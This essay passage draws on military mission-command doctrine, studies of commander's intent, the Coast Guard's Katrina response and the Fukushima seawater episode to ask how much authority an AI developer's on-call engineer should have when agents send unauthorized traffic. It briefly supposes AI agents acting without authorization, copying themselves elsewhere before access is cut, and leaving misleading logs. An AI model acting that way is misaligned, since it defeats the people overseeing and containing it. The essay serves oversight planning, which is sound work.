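Several of the Army's considerations lead to different answers when applied to two of the decisions at 02:00. The entries below come from reasoning rather than doctrine.

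| Consideration | Cutting the agents' network access | Calling the government |
|---|---|---|
| Need for synchronization | Low, since it affects mainly one run | High, since executives, lawyers and officials must work together |
| Risk if the alarm is false | Low, since access is easy to restore | High, since nobody can take the call back |
| Legal and ethical ambiguity | Low, since the company owns the network | High, unless someone has settled whom to call and what to disclose |
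| Training | Engineers can practice it often | Few engineers will have done it |
| Trust | Executives know their engineers | Officials have probably never met the caller |

The engineer should therefore have wide freedom to make one decision and little freedom to make the other, even on the same night with the same information. A company that considers only how much it trusts its engineers would miss this difference.

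It could also change some of the entries in advance. The Army expects the higher commander to identify and reduce risk, including ethical risk, so that subordinates don't face it unnecessarily. Lawyers could decide beforehand which office to call and what the caller may disclose, which would leave the engineer fewer ways to make a mistake.

The Army does not say how to weigh these considerations. It also holds that subordinates generally need more initiative when circumstances change faster. The speed of an AI crisis would therefore favor loose control, even though legal ambiguity would favor tight control. Someone has to choose between loose and tight control for each type of action, preferably before the crisis.

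### What the Air Force keeps at the top

The Air Force has a stronger reason than the Army to keep some control at the top, since the same aircraft can be useful in several places on the same day. In 2021 it changed its formula from "centralized control, decentralized execution" to "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution", according to the Standard-Examiner's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*. One senior commander sets priorities for the whole theater. Commanders at scattered bases receive authority to plan and coordinate so that they can continue if they lose contact, and the people closest to the fight decide on tactics.

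The Air Force also says that mission command does not let subordinates make decisions outside their commander's legal authority or ignore established procedures. It considers mission command a poor fit for nuclear operations and for some offensive cyber and space operations, which require consistency and leave little room for mistakes. A commander may also keep a decision because subordinates lack the information to make it. The Air Force warns that a subordinate may accept a risk without being able to see its wider consequences. The engineer deciding whether to call the government is in a similar position.

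An order can delegate authority permanently, temporarily or on a condition. Conditional authority would suit the 02:00 case. For example, a company could allow an engineer to warn an outside victim only if no executive had answered within ten minutes.

Such a condition might have helped near the Bosnian town of Bihac on 12 March 1994, when Bosnian Serb artillery shelled French troops serving with the United Nations. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help. The UN Secretary-General's special representative, who had to approve any strike, spent hours seeking a political solution. He approved the strike at midnight, but the mission was cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and difficulty finding the targets again. The Air Force treats this as a lesson against holding on to authority, but there was a case for reserving the decision because an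 air strike can have political consequences that a pilot cannot judge. The greater fault may have been that nobody had set a deadline for the decision.

The Air Force's other warning comes from the bombing of North Vietnam in 1972. Strategic Air Command, which was organized for nuclear war, planned most of the B-52 missions from Nebraska. It repeatedly sent the bombers toward Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and forbade evasive maneuvers on bomb runs. Crews knew these instructions contributed to their losses, but headquarters didn't listen to them. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 bombers. The Air Force still considers this rigidity essential for nuclear weapons, so it criticizes headquarters only for applying the same rules to a different kind of mission. Both examples involve too much control, so they are little help in judging what happens when subordinates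 act freely and make mistakes.

### NATO doctrine and the Navy's "command by negation"

A draft table from U.S. Army Europe and Africa lists the command and control part of AJP-3, NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, as the counterpart to ADP 6-0. ADP 6-0 also implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces, and its vocabulary changed in 2019 partly to match allied terms. This makes it easier for officers from different countries to work together, but they may still differ on when to act without asking. The U.S. Army attributes trust partly to a common background, education and language for operations, which vary more across an alliance than within one army. An officer in a multinational headquarters would therefore have more reason to check before departing from orders.

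The U.S. Navy's practice of "command by negation" makes that check faster. A subordinate announces an action and proceeds without waiting for a reply, unless the superior stops it. The Army recommends a similar daily habit. As far as possible, subordinates should report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander specifically refuses. This lets commanders and subordinates learn how each other thinks before an emergency.

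At 02:00 the engineer could message the executives that the agents will lose network access at 02:05 unless someone objects. An executive who knows about an authorized test has five minutes to say so. But silence can mean that the executives agree, that they are asleep, or that the message never arrived. This ambiguity matters much more for calling the government than for cutting the network, which is easy to undo. A company using command by negation would therefore have to list the decisions for which silence is enough and say how long to wait.

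## Do subordinates understand the intent they are given?

The Army's rules for departing from orders all rely on a subordinate knowing what the commander wants. Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, tested whether company commanders in four battalions knew this and found that they often didn't. His study was small, and its results can be interpreted in more than one way.

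*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) points out that people in air traffic control and nuclear power plants also have to adapt a distant supervisor's plans, though Shattuck's evidence comes only from soldiers.

### Four battalions and 32 surprises

Two armor battalions, a mechanized infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real scenario from the Army's National Training Center, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They thought they were practicing writing orders and did not know that Shattuck was studying intent.

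Shattuck then presented two surprises. In the first, the companies could not complete their mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the second, they finished the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck considered the battalion commanders' statements of intent sufficient to guide a response to either.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two unexpected events, for a total of 32 episodes. Each battalion commander described what the company commanders should do in response. The company commanders, who had not heard this, described what they would do, and the battalion commander compared the answers.

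| How to count a match | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander called it a match | 17 | 53% |
| Leaving out three that matched by coincidence | 14 | 44% |
| Also leaving out three that differed in substance | 11 | 34% |

In the three coincidences, the company commander misread the information and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three cases, the company commander chose a substantially different action, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Shattuck excluded all six and arrived at 34 percent.

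The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better. With only 16 officers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it does not support the idea that people learn each other's intentions simply by working together long enough.

### What separated success from failure

Successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and intent statement in the battalion's order and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring companies before acting.

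Unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the intent at all. It may be that reading it led to better decisions, or that more careful officers both read it and decided well. The unsuccessful commanders also made several other kinds of mistake:

- One wanted to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way.
- A few refused to act until they had more information.
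- Some had information about the enemy but left it out of their picture of the battle.
- Some stuck to their assigned mission even though an unexpected event nearby threatened the whole operation.
- Some disagreed with their battalion commander about the meaning of a doctrinal term, such as "delay".

Only some of these are failures to understand intent. A clearer statement would not have taught the first officer how long it takes to move a company. But the disagreement over vocabulary is purely a communication problem, and an AI company could easily have the same one. One engineer might take "contain the agents" to mean cutting their network access, while another takes it to mean stopping the run.

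### Did Shattuck set the wrong test?

*Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (Stewart, 2009), a Canadian defense scientist's review of research on intent, makes the most serious criticism of the 34 percent figure. Shattuck's battalion commanders judged whether a subordinate's answer matched their own. But a commander's intent usually allows several good answers, and some of the 15 responses that did not match may have been among them. The three "right lines" cases suggest that battalion commanders would accept an answer they had not thought of. If those three count, the figure is 44 percent, and it could be higher if any of the 15 also served the intent.

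Stewart borrows a distinction from David Alberts and Richard Hayes. Superiors in a "problem solving" army give guidance meant to lead subordinates to a particular solution, while those in a "problem bounding" army set limits and accept any solution within them. Alberts and Hayes classify the U.S. Army as problem solving and the British Army as problem bounding. A survey of 30 officers from each army is consistent with this. Asked what mattered most to them as commanders, over 80 percent of the British officers chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent and about 30 percent chose the task. Stewart calls any interpretation of these results speculative.

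*Command Intent*, a collection of research papers edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), describes a different test that would avoid the problem, though its designers had not yet tried it. The senior commander reads the subordinates' orders and judges only whether they make the best use of the available forces to serve the intent.

Shattuck wanted matching answers because units that each pick their own acceptable solution may fail to support each other. He cites Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, in which Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great independence. An entire brigade once watched while two others fought for an objective, and Dayan later blamed the lack of a strong controlling hand.

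The study has other limits. The surprises were on paper, so nobody was tired or frightened, and nobody found out whether the battalion commander's answer would have worked. In some episodes the subordinate may have had the better idea. The sample is also small. If the 32 episodes are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 34 percent figure is about 20 to 52 percent. The true interval is probably wider, because each officer answered twice.

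### What commanders write down

Some of the misunderstanding may come from the intent statements themselves. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. Most had between 76 and 200 words, so many were longer than the brief paragraph that doctrine recommends.

Klein and his colleagues also went through 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises, sorting each passage by the kind of information it contained. Nearly all the statements described the desired outcome, but only eight mentioned the higher-level goals that the mission served. More than a third of the content concerned the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the orders and was the part most likely to go out of date. Klein suggested that the higher-level goals may have been missing because nobody was playing the division or corps above the brigade.

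One brigade commander at the National Training Center took pride in his clear statements of intent. Shattuck reprints one that is more than 200 words long and consists mostly of instructions to individual units, down to which hill the light infantry should secure. Read literally, it meant that a subordinate who failed at one of those tasks would have failed to achieve the intent. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked for clarification of his unit's mission from the brigade commander, who, somewhat frustrated, told him to "take care of this" because otherwise another task force could not get through. Shattuck thought this statement, which gave the battalion commander the reason for his task, was arguably clearer than the written one.

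In *Commander's Intent Redux*, Rolls (2025), a Canadian infantry officer, draws on the work of Shattuck and Klein to argue that his army should abolish the separate paragraph on intent. Commanders would instead put the purpose in the mission statement and give a reason for every task they assign. He points out that Canadian orders had no intent paragraph as late as 1991. Jon Cox, another Canadian officer, had objected to an earlier version of the argument, saying that the real problem was poor writing and that rules on drafting intent would limit commanders' flexibility.

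Shattuck's results do not really support abolishing the intent statement, since the successful company commanders were the ones who used it. The results fit better with the other half of Rolls's proposal, which is to attach a reason to each task. Such a reason is hard to overlook, even for someone who never reads the paragraph on intent.

### What commanders leave unsaid

The brigade commander's spoken answer was short partly because his listener already knew the plan and the other units. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defense researchers, have built a theory of command around this kind of background knowledge. In a chapter of *The Operational Art*, they divide intent into two parts (Pigeau and McCann, 2006). Explicit intent is what the commander says or writes, including any later explanation. Implicit intent is what the commander leaves out to save time but assumes subordinates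 understand, including expectations they have picked up from the commander, from military training and from the society they grew up in. Pigeau and McCann compare intent to an iceberg, with explicit intent as the small part above the water.

One of their examples is an order to secure an area so that humanitarian aid can reach it. Suppose a hungry crowd then blocks the road. The order doesn't mention crowds, but every soldier should know not to shoot at this one. No commander could write down everything subordinates must not do, because unacceptable actions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. Shared ideas about what is legal, ethical and professional rule out most of them in advance, which leaves the subordinate far fewer options to choose from.

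In a new situation, subordinates rely mostly on implicit intent, because a commander can give explicit guidance only about events he or she has imagined. When something else happens, the subordinate still knows the stated purpose, but has to judge what risks the commander would take to achieve it and what the commander would refuse to sacrifice.

At 02:00 the engineer might have a written instruction to limit harm to outsiders, but it probably doesn't cover whether the executives would rather lose two weeks of work than let a suspected intrusion continue for another hour. An engineer who once saw them delay a product over a smaller risk will guess that they would, and one who saw a colleague reprimanded for a false alarm will guess that they wouldn't, regardless of the instruction's wording.

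According to Pigeau and McCann, subordinates need to share the commander's knowledge and also have a comparable ability to reason about a new problem and a comparable commitment to solving it. Complete agreement would require subordinates identical to the commander, so commanders have to compensate by explaining more, choosing their teams carefully or giving the hardest tasks to the most capable people.

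Commanders seem to feel they can explain less as time passes. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to draw a graph of how much effort they put into making their intent clear over a 12-month operation. Most drew high effort for the first four to six months and then a decline. Pigeau and McCann suggest that the commanders had become confident that their subordinates understood them. The graphs do not show whether that confidence was justified, and Shattuck's finding about length of service is a reason to doubt it.

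The theory still needs testing. In one chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, David Bryant and two colleagues warn that nobody has shown how much each layer of expectations influences behavior. They also say researchers risk circular reasoning if they define good command by shared intent and then credit shared intent for producing it.

### Later experiments

Andrew Leggatt ran a much larger experiment in a headquarters spread across several countries. On each of four days, more than 100 participants judged whether six statements accurately described what their commander, a U.S. Marine major general, intended. The groups closest to the commander in the organization did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Physical location made no difference except in the non-English-speaking countries, where participants did worse but were just as confident.

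Keith Stewart, reviewing the experiment in Stouffer and Farley's book, suggests that spotting a false statement may depend more on implicit intent, because orders rarely list what a commander does not want. Leggatt's result seems to conflict with Shattuck's finding that longer service made no clear difference, but closeness is different from length of service. A company commander could serve for 21 months and rarely hear the battalion commander explain a decision, while a planner on the general's staff might hear several explanations a day.

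Subordinates can also largely agree with each other and still be wrong about what their leader wants. In an Australian army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy gave brigade commanders and their subordinates one-sentence scenarios and asked them to rank four possible responses by how well they fitted the intent. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their superior. The sample was too small for formal analysis.

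Those experiments tested how well people understood an intent but did not vary its wording. *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* describes one that did. Teams playing a game received one of two statements of intent, and those whose statement expressed the goal in authoritative terms scored significantly better on measures of teamwork. This does not contradict Shattuck, because a team can work well together toward something its commander did not intend. More authoritative wording also would not have helped the company commanders who did not consult the statement.

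### Practicing on the same surprise

Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method that a unit could run with a video camera and a television. The executive officer, who is the unit's second-in-command, runs it in six steps:

1. The commander and staff write an order and brief the subordinate commanders.
2. The subordinates write their own orders and brief them back.
3. The executive officer invents three to five surprises. Each must make the assigned mission impossible, or complete it unexpectedly early, while leaving the commander's intent valid.
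4. The commander responds to each surprise on camera, reasoning aloud about what each subordinate should do.
5. Each subordinate responds to the same surprises on camera, also reasoning aloud.
6. Everyone watches the recordings together, and the executive officer helps them find where their reasoning differed.

Recording the answers separately keeps subordinates from adopting the commander's view. Comparing the reasoning matters as much as comparing the decisions, because three of the 17 matches in Shattuck's study were luck and would have looked like successes to anyone who checked only the decisions. The discussion may also show that a subordinate relies too heavily on written orders, or that two people use the same term differently. An AI company could run the exercise with its executives and on-call engineers, using the 02:00 case as one of the surprises.

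Shattuck predicted that the method would "dramatically improve" how units communicate and use intent if relations within the unit were healthy. The four battalion commanders in his study said they had learned a great deal from it, but he did not test whether their units performed better afterward.

*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a simpler version that fits on a pocket card. The leader describes a scenario and changes it with "what if" questions. Subordinates say what they would do and why, and the leader discusses with them whether that fits the intent. In the sample scenario, a soldier returns from leave and reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting with other men in a bar. No order covers this, so the answer depends on what the leader values.

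In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams spent 45 to 75 minutes talking through at least two scenarios. Afterward, the subordinates' questionnaire answers were significantly closer to their leader's than before, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But Orvis and colleagues had no comparison group, so an hour of ordinary conversation might have worked as well. Some teams were also formed that day with a randomly chosen leader, so they had more to learn than an established unit would have. The soldiers never had to act on what they had learned, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have done better than Shattuck's company commanders when a plan failed.

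## What must be in place before authority can be delegated?

An organization needs competence, mutual trust and shared understanding before it can safely delegate authority. These are three of the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command. They describe people rather than orders, and each depends on the other two. The Army has struggled to build them. The U.S. Coast Guard came closer to doing so, and its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is an example of delegated authority working well in a civilian emergency.

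### How the three depend on one another

A commander learns to trust subordinates by watching them do the job well. Subordinates get better at the job by making decisions, which they can do only if the commander trusts them enough to allow it. Trust and shared understanding also strengthen each other. People who trust their commander report bad news early, which gives everyone a more accurate picture. A commander who knows how a subordinate sees the situation can predict what that person will do.

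Withholding authority can also keep juniors from becoming ready for it. War Room describes focus groups in which colonels, lieutenant colonels and the most senior sergeants doubted whether captains, majors and mid-ranking sergeants had enough experience to run training at their home bases. These doubts, along with rigid regulations, led many senior leaders to micromanage routine tasks. This presumably gave their juniors fewer chances to gain the experience their seniors doubted they had.

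An organization fails in different ways depending on whether it lacks competence, trust or shared understanding. Suppose the on-call engineer at 02:00 is competent but doesn't trust the executives. The engineer knows how to cut the agents' network access but expects blame if the traffic turns out to be a test, so waits until 03:30. An engineer who has the executives' trust but lacks competence may act at once and disconnect the wrong machines. If two competent, trusted engineers lack a shared understanding, one may cut the connection that the other is using to trace the intrusion.

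A company needs to know which of the three it lacks before it chooses a remedy, because training would not help an engineer who fears blame, and encouragement would make an unskilled engineer more dangerous.

### The U.S. Army's "say-do gap"

By 2019 the Army had been teaching mission command for years, yet General Mark Milley, then its chief of staff, admitted that "we preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it" day to day. *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* (Voss, 2019), an article from the Army's press office, calls this a "say-do gap". General Stephen Townsend, who was in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

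Townsend was especially worried about young leaders. *US Advise-and-Assist Missions Erode Leadership Skills, Army General Says* (2019) reports his view that missions in Iraq and Afghanistan had made them less confident and less willing to make decisions. Army Times' *The past decade of war has eroded the decision making confidence* (2019) reports that officers as senior as majors had needed a brigadier general's permission and a stack of documents to drive a few kilometers to visit a partner unit. Officers who have spent a deployment asking permission for such routine trips are unlikely to start departing from orders in the next war because a manual allows it.

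Some of this control was reasonable when a single ambush could have political consequences, but it outlasted those conditions. According to The Army Leader's *Adopting Mission Command*, Townsend also blamed a bureaucratic focus on readiness and a centralized approach to training. War Room says such controls accumulate because the Army instinctively responds to a problem by writing a checklist and making the whole chain of command approve similar activities in future. Soldiers had to fill in a risk worksheet before traveling for leisure.

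Technology can have a similar effect. *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* argues that word processing allowed headquarters to write longer orders, which became wordy and hard to understand. Headquarters could undermine mission command this way without deciding to abandon it. An AI company's statement of intent could become just as hard to understand if every legal review added a paragraph.

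*U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) summarizes a deeper explanation from the military scholar Eitan Shamir. The Prussian practice grew slowly out of Prussian society and the needs of its campaigns. An army that borrows the idea has much less time and a different culture. It selects the parts that suit the army it would like to be, which creates a gap of interpretation. A second gap, of "praxis," then opens between the doctrine and what people do.

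The Army responded to its say-do gap partly by rewriting its doctrine, which may have been the wrong approach. Major Ryan Alexander, in a 2020 U.S. Army student monograph, counts up to five rewrites of a single command manual since 2003 and blames the constant changes for confusion. He also objects to Townsend's remark that mission command is "just good leadership", because a leader who believes that has no reason to learn the other principles. He still thinks the 2019 manual can help if the Army trains its leaders in it and then tests them. A company that announces a statement of intent without training its leaders in it or testing them is likely to develop a similar gap.

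### What soldiers said about trust

The Army's survey results are less gloomy than its generals' accounts. In *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)*, Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2016) analyzed answers from 20,015 soldiers ranked from sergeant to colonel. Between 71 and 78 percent rated their immediate superior as effective at demonstrating each principle of mission command. About three-quarters said subordinates could decide how best to do their duties, and a similar share said subordinates could learn from honest mistakes.

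Hinds and Steele report in a 2012 article that 24 percent of leaders in an earlier Army survey, from 2010, believed honest mistakes were held against them. Thirty percent thought their unit had a "zero-defect mentality", in which any error is unacceptable. The two surveys used different questions, so they cannot show a trend, but in both, roughly a quarter of leaders lacked clear confidence that they could safely make an honest mistake.

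A quarter is a lot for an organization that relies on whoever is on duty. If five of a company's twenty on-call engineers expected punishment for a false alarm, one of them would be on shift about one night in four, and the executives would probably not know which nights.

Two patterns in the 2015 survey may explain why Townsend was more worried than the figures seemed to warrant. Soldiers tended to rate their own superior more favorably than leaders in general, so a sergeant could approve of a particular captain and still doubt the Army. People of higher rank also tended to see leadership more favorably. Senior sergeants and officers from major upward were more likely than those below them to report that their organization's leaders trusted its members. Executives who ask each other whether staff feel free to act may likewise get too favorable an answer.

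Riley and colleagues also found that trust was higher in units where people could make decisions about their own duties and learn from honest mistakes. This fits the idea that delegation builds trust, but commanders may also delegate more in units that already have it. Neither survey included observations of what soldiers did when their orders no longer fit the situation. Also, only 16.1 percent of those invited to take the 2010 survey responded. Hinds and Steele express high confidence in the results because the sample was large and random, but the results would still be biased if the soldiers who ignored the survey were more or less trusting than those who answered.

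### The Coast Guard after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded New Orleans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Coast Guard's response in *Coast Guard* (2006). GAO estimated that 60,000 people needed rescue and that the Coast Guard saved more than 33,500 of them, including 9,409 patients and others it evacuated from hospitals. The Coast Guard made its first rescue about nine hours after landfall, and three hours later about 29 of its helicopters were working over the city. Coast Guard officials reported no accidents or casualties in 17 days of air and boat operations. Two congressional investigations criticized several other federal agencies but generally spared the Coast Guard.

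The Coast Guard's standing principle of "on-scene initiative" lets its people act within their authority without waiting for direction from above. A junior pilot used it soon after the storm. She had flown a C-130, a large transport plane, to New Orleans to inspect environmental damage. When she realized that the rescue helicopters could not talk to hospitals or to officials at safe landing areas, she dropped the inspection and used her plane to relay messages between them.

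All three preconditions helped her. She knew what her plane's radios could do and what helicopter crews needed. She knew from the principle that the service expected someone of her rank to make such decisions. She also knew how to prioritize rescue against inspection, because saving lives was among the objectives in the commander's intent for hurricanes. The decision was fairly easy, since another plane could inspect the damage later. She risked nothing comparable to a false warning to a government.

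Her colleagues could work with people they had never met. One helicopter crew had a pilot from Florida, a copilot from Alabama and a rescue swimmer from Alaska. The Coast Guard teaches the same procedures everywhere and sends inspectors to check that crews follow them, so any group of its aviators can fly together. Mechanics arriving in Mobile, Alabama, could also repair aircraft from other stations. These standard procedures made initiative safer, because each person could predict what the others would do.

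The Coast Guard had also planned for the loss of communications, and its plans allowed people to act with little or no guidance from their commanders. Units had to exercise their hurricane plans every year. District staff moved their headquarters from New Orleans to St. Louis before the storm, and crews took aircraft and ships out of its path. One objective in the intent was to protect the Coast Guard's own people and equipment, since helicopters wrecked by the storm could not have rescued anyone.

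Other agencies lacked some of these advantages. The Coast Guard's legal authority to conduct rescues is always in force, whereas parts of the federal response depended on a formal declaration. GAO considers this authority uniquely helpful, though the dates it gives suggest the benefit was limited. The President had declared an emergency in Louisiana two days before landfall. The Secretary of Homeland Security did not declare Katrina an "incident of national significance" until the day after landfall, when Coast Guard crews were already rescuing people.

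Daily practice was probably a greater advantage. In 2004 the Coast Guard responded to more than 32,000 calls for rescue assistance, or nearly 90 a day. Most organizations that plan for catastrophes never get to practice on smaller real ones. The Coast Guard also had many aircraft and sent more than 45 percent of them to the Gulf. With the same culture but no helicopters, it would have saved far fewer people.

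Cooperation was weaker between organizations. The Coast Guard ran one rescue command center in New Orleans and the Louisiana National Guard ran another, and rescuers from different organizations did not always coordinate. The government had never fully integrated its national plans for disaster response and for search and rescue. Even if each organization had skilled people and trusted them, two organizations could still have sent boats to the same street while neither sent one to the next.

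GAO cautions that it may be hard to say exactly why the Coast Guard did so well. Its auditors relied heavily on interviews with Coast Guard officials, who had an obvious reason to credit their own principles. The review makes a good case that on-scene initiative helped, but it cannot separate the effect of initiative from the effects of training, equipment and legal authority.

### How a frontier developer compares

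A frontier developer is likely to do best on technical competence. Its engineers build the systems they would have to stop, and they may understand an unfamiliar log better than any official could. Software companies also commonly keep engineers on call at night and let them undo a faulty update without asking an executive first. Letting them cut an agent's network access would be a modest extension of that practice. Executives could reasonably allow that without also letting an engineer speak for the company to a victim or the government, which would be a larger step.

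Staff turnover and rapid growth make competence and trust harder to build. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of them will have been there for less than twelve months. But long acquaintance is not enough by itself, since Shattuck found no clear benefit from longer service. The Coast Guard's mixed crews also managed without it. A fast-growing developer could copy the Coast Guard by teaching every on-call engineer the same first steps and the same meaning of terms such as "contain". It would also have to check that each team followed them, which teams used to choosing their own tools may not welcome.

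Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer has good reasons to limit who knows about an unreleased model, because rivals or foreign governments may want to steal it. But the 02:00 engineer can't rule out an authorized test if the team running it keeps its schedule secret. In 2026, OpenAI was slow to grasp what its agents' unauthorized traffic meant. That is consistent with a weak shared picture, though it doesn't prove that secrecy was to blame. A company could reduce the problem by, for example, letting one duty officer see all the test schedules and answer yes or no when an engineer calls to ask whether something is an authorized test.

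Trust between safety staff and executives may be the most fragile of the three. Nobody in the Coast Guard stood to gain from leaving people on roofs, but a developer that stops a training run can lose money and its lead over a rival. Safety staff may suspect executives will put the release date first, and executives may suspect safety staff want an excuse to stop. Formal authority to stop a run would not remove either suspicion. Staff will probably judge the executives by what happened to the last person who raised a false alarm, and if that person lost a promotion, a written promise of support won't persuade many of them.

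Milley wanted the Army to practice mission command even in routine administrative work, and the same advice suits organizations preparing for an AI crisis. An engineer who normally needs three signatures to pause a minor experiment will probably look for them during a crisis too. Letting staff make small, reversible decisions in ordinary weeks would show executives how good their staff's judgment is and show staff how executives react to mistakes.

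### Can people be competent at something that has never happened?

AI developers cannot practice on a real catastrophe the way the Coast Guard could practice rescues every day, and past incidents may be a poor guide to a more capable model. If Peter Huang is right that no manual could cover every contingency, even specialists would be improvising. On this view, nobody is competent to handle such a crisis, and delegating a decision only moves it from one unprepared person to another.

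But a new event often consists largely of familiar tasks. After Katrina, Coast Guard rescue swimmers who had trained for the sea had to lift people from rooftops among power lines. They already knew how to hoist someone into a helicopter, and they worked out the rest as they went. When crowds grew angry, crews broke with standard procedure and lowered two swimmers at once, one to decide who should go first and the other to help people into the helicopter. Swimmers also chose a leader from among the survivors to keep order. When the Coast Guard's data network failed, staff opened commercial email accounts.

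An AI crisis would also involve familiar tasks, such as cutting access, saving the logs, finding out which other teams had seen the problem, and handing over to the next shift. Drills can make these routine, which leaves people more attention for whatever is new. They can also teach colleagues how each other thinks, as the Prussian war games did, even if the scenario never happens. Drills would help less with judgments that depend on how an unfamiliar model behaves, such as whether it has really stopped.

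The comparison with Katrina is limited because an AI system, unlike a flood, might react to the people responding to it. It might copy itself elsewhere before an engineer cuts its access, or leave misleading logs. A team that had practiced one response until it became automatic might then stop investigating too early. The company should design some drills so that the usual first step appears to work but doesn't.

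## What does the Fukushima plant manager's defiance of headquarters show?

On 12 March 2011 Masao Yoshida, the manager of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, loudly ordered his staff to stop pumping seawater into a damaged reactor. He had already told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order. Yoshida's superiors had heard his case and told him to stop, whereas the Coast Guard pilot after Katrina belonged to a service that expected her to use her own judgment. Yoshida had good reasons to carry on, but he deceived headquarters for more than ten weeks, and later analyses suggest that little of the water reached the reactor.

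### How the order to stop came about

On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and melts unless something cools it. At Unit 1 the normal cooling systems had failed, so crews used fire engines to pump fresh water into the building's firefighting pipes, which connected to the reactor.

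Fresh water was limited, but seawater can permanently disable a reactor, and critics suspected that TEPCO had delayed using it to save the reactor. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* replies that Yoshida ordered preparations at noon on 12 March, while fresh water was still flowing, and that TEPCO's president approved. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* adds that at 15:18 the company faxed the nuclear regulator and the cabinet's information center to say it would inject seawater as soon as it was ready. TEPCO is unlikely to have sent that fax if it was trying to save the reactor.

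The times below come from TEPCO's records and from *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the government investigation's interim report.

| Time on 12 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:53 | Fresh water stops after about 80,000 liters |
| 15:36 | An explosion at Unit 1 damages the hoses laid for seawater |
| 17:55 | The industry minister orders TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater |
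| 19:04 | Seawater injection begins |
| 19:06 | TEPCO tells the regulator |
| About 19:25 | TEPCO's liaison reports that the prime minister's office has not approved, and headquarters decides to suspend |
| 19:27 | TEPCO tells the government's emergency center that injection has stopped |
| 20:20 | Yoshida announces that injection is resuming |

In fact the pumping never stopped between 19:25 and 20:20. Yoshida announced a restart because nearly everyone around him believed it had.

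### What the prime minister's office had asked

Early that evening, Prime Minister Naoto Kan was discussing seawater and evacuation zones with advisers in his office building. He asked whether seawater might cause "recriticality", a restart of the nuclear chain reaction in the fuel. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the government's Nuclear Safety Commission, told him there was little need to worry. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official acting as the company's liaison, agreed with Madarame that getting water into the reactor came first, even if it had to be seawater.

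Kan was not fully convinced. He and his ministers had found that officials at these discussions either stayed silent or gave vague explanations, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the investigation's final report. They had come to distrust the officials strongly, which may have made reassurance harder to accept.

Someone asked how soon they had to decide. Takekuro knew about the damaged hoses and said the work might take another hour or two, so the group took a break until about 19:30. TEPCO was to find out whether it had pumps for seawater, whether the pipes were intact, and whether it could still control the reactor afterward.

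When Takekuro phoned Yoshida for the answers, he learned that the seawater was already flowing. Officials in the building's basement had heard this at about 19:15, but the news had not reached the fifth floor. Takekuro asked Yoshida to stop because the discussion was still going on.

In this account, Kan asked questions and Takekuro turned them into a request to stop. The interim report calls the account tentative because the investigators had not yet interviewed Kan. That spring, a joint government and TEPCO crisis office gave a different version, in which the prime minister's office itself conveyed a concern about recriticality and TEPCO suspended the work in response. In both versions, Kan did not order a halt.

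TEPCO had expected to report to the regulator and had never planned to keep a liaison in the prime minister's office. It sent Takekuro there to explain the situation, and he ended up staying, with a mobile phone as his main source of information. The people on the fifth floor had learned of that afternoon's explosion from television.

### Why each level saw the choice differently

Takekuro thought he could settle the matter quickly. He planned to describe the water already pumped as a test, so that Prime Minister Kan would still appear to be making the decision. Kan approved the use of seawater soon after the meeting resumed, as Takekuro had expected.

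TEPCO's headquarters also considered the injection urgent and had raised no objection when Yoshida prepared it. But Kan headed the national nuclear emergency headquarters, and TEPCO's managers assumed he was still taking advice on whether to use seawater, so they felt they could not go ahead without him. When Yoshida consulted headquarters and Sakae Muto, an executive vice president stationed near the plant, by teleconference, Muto gave him the same answer.

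Yoshida was thinking about the reactor, which he expected to get steadily worse during a suspension, and nobody could tell him how long the suspension would last. If he continued and the prime minister then said no, he could still turn off the pumps.

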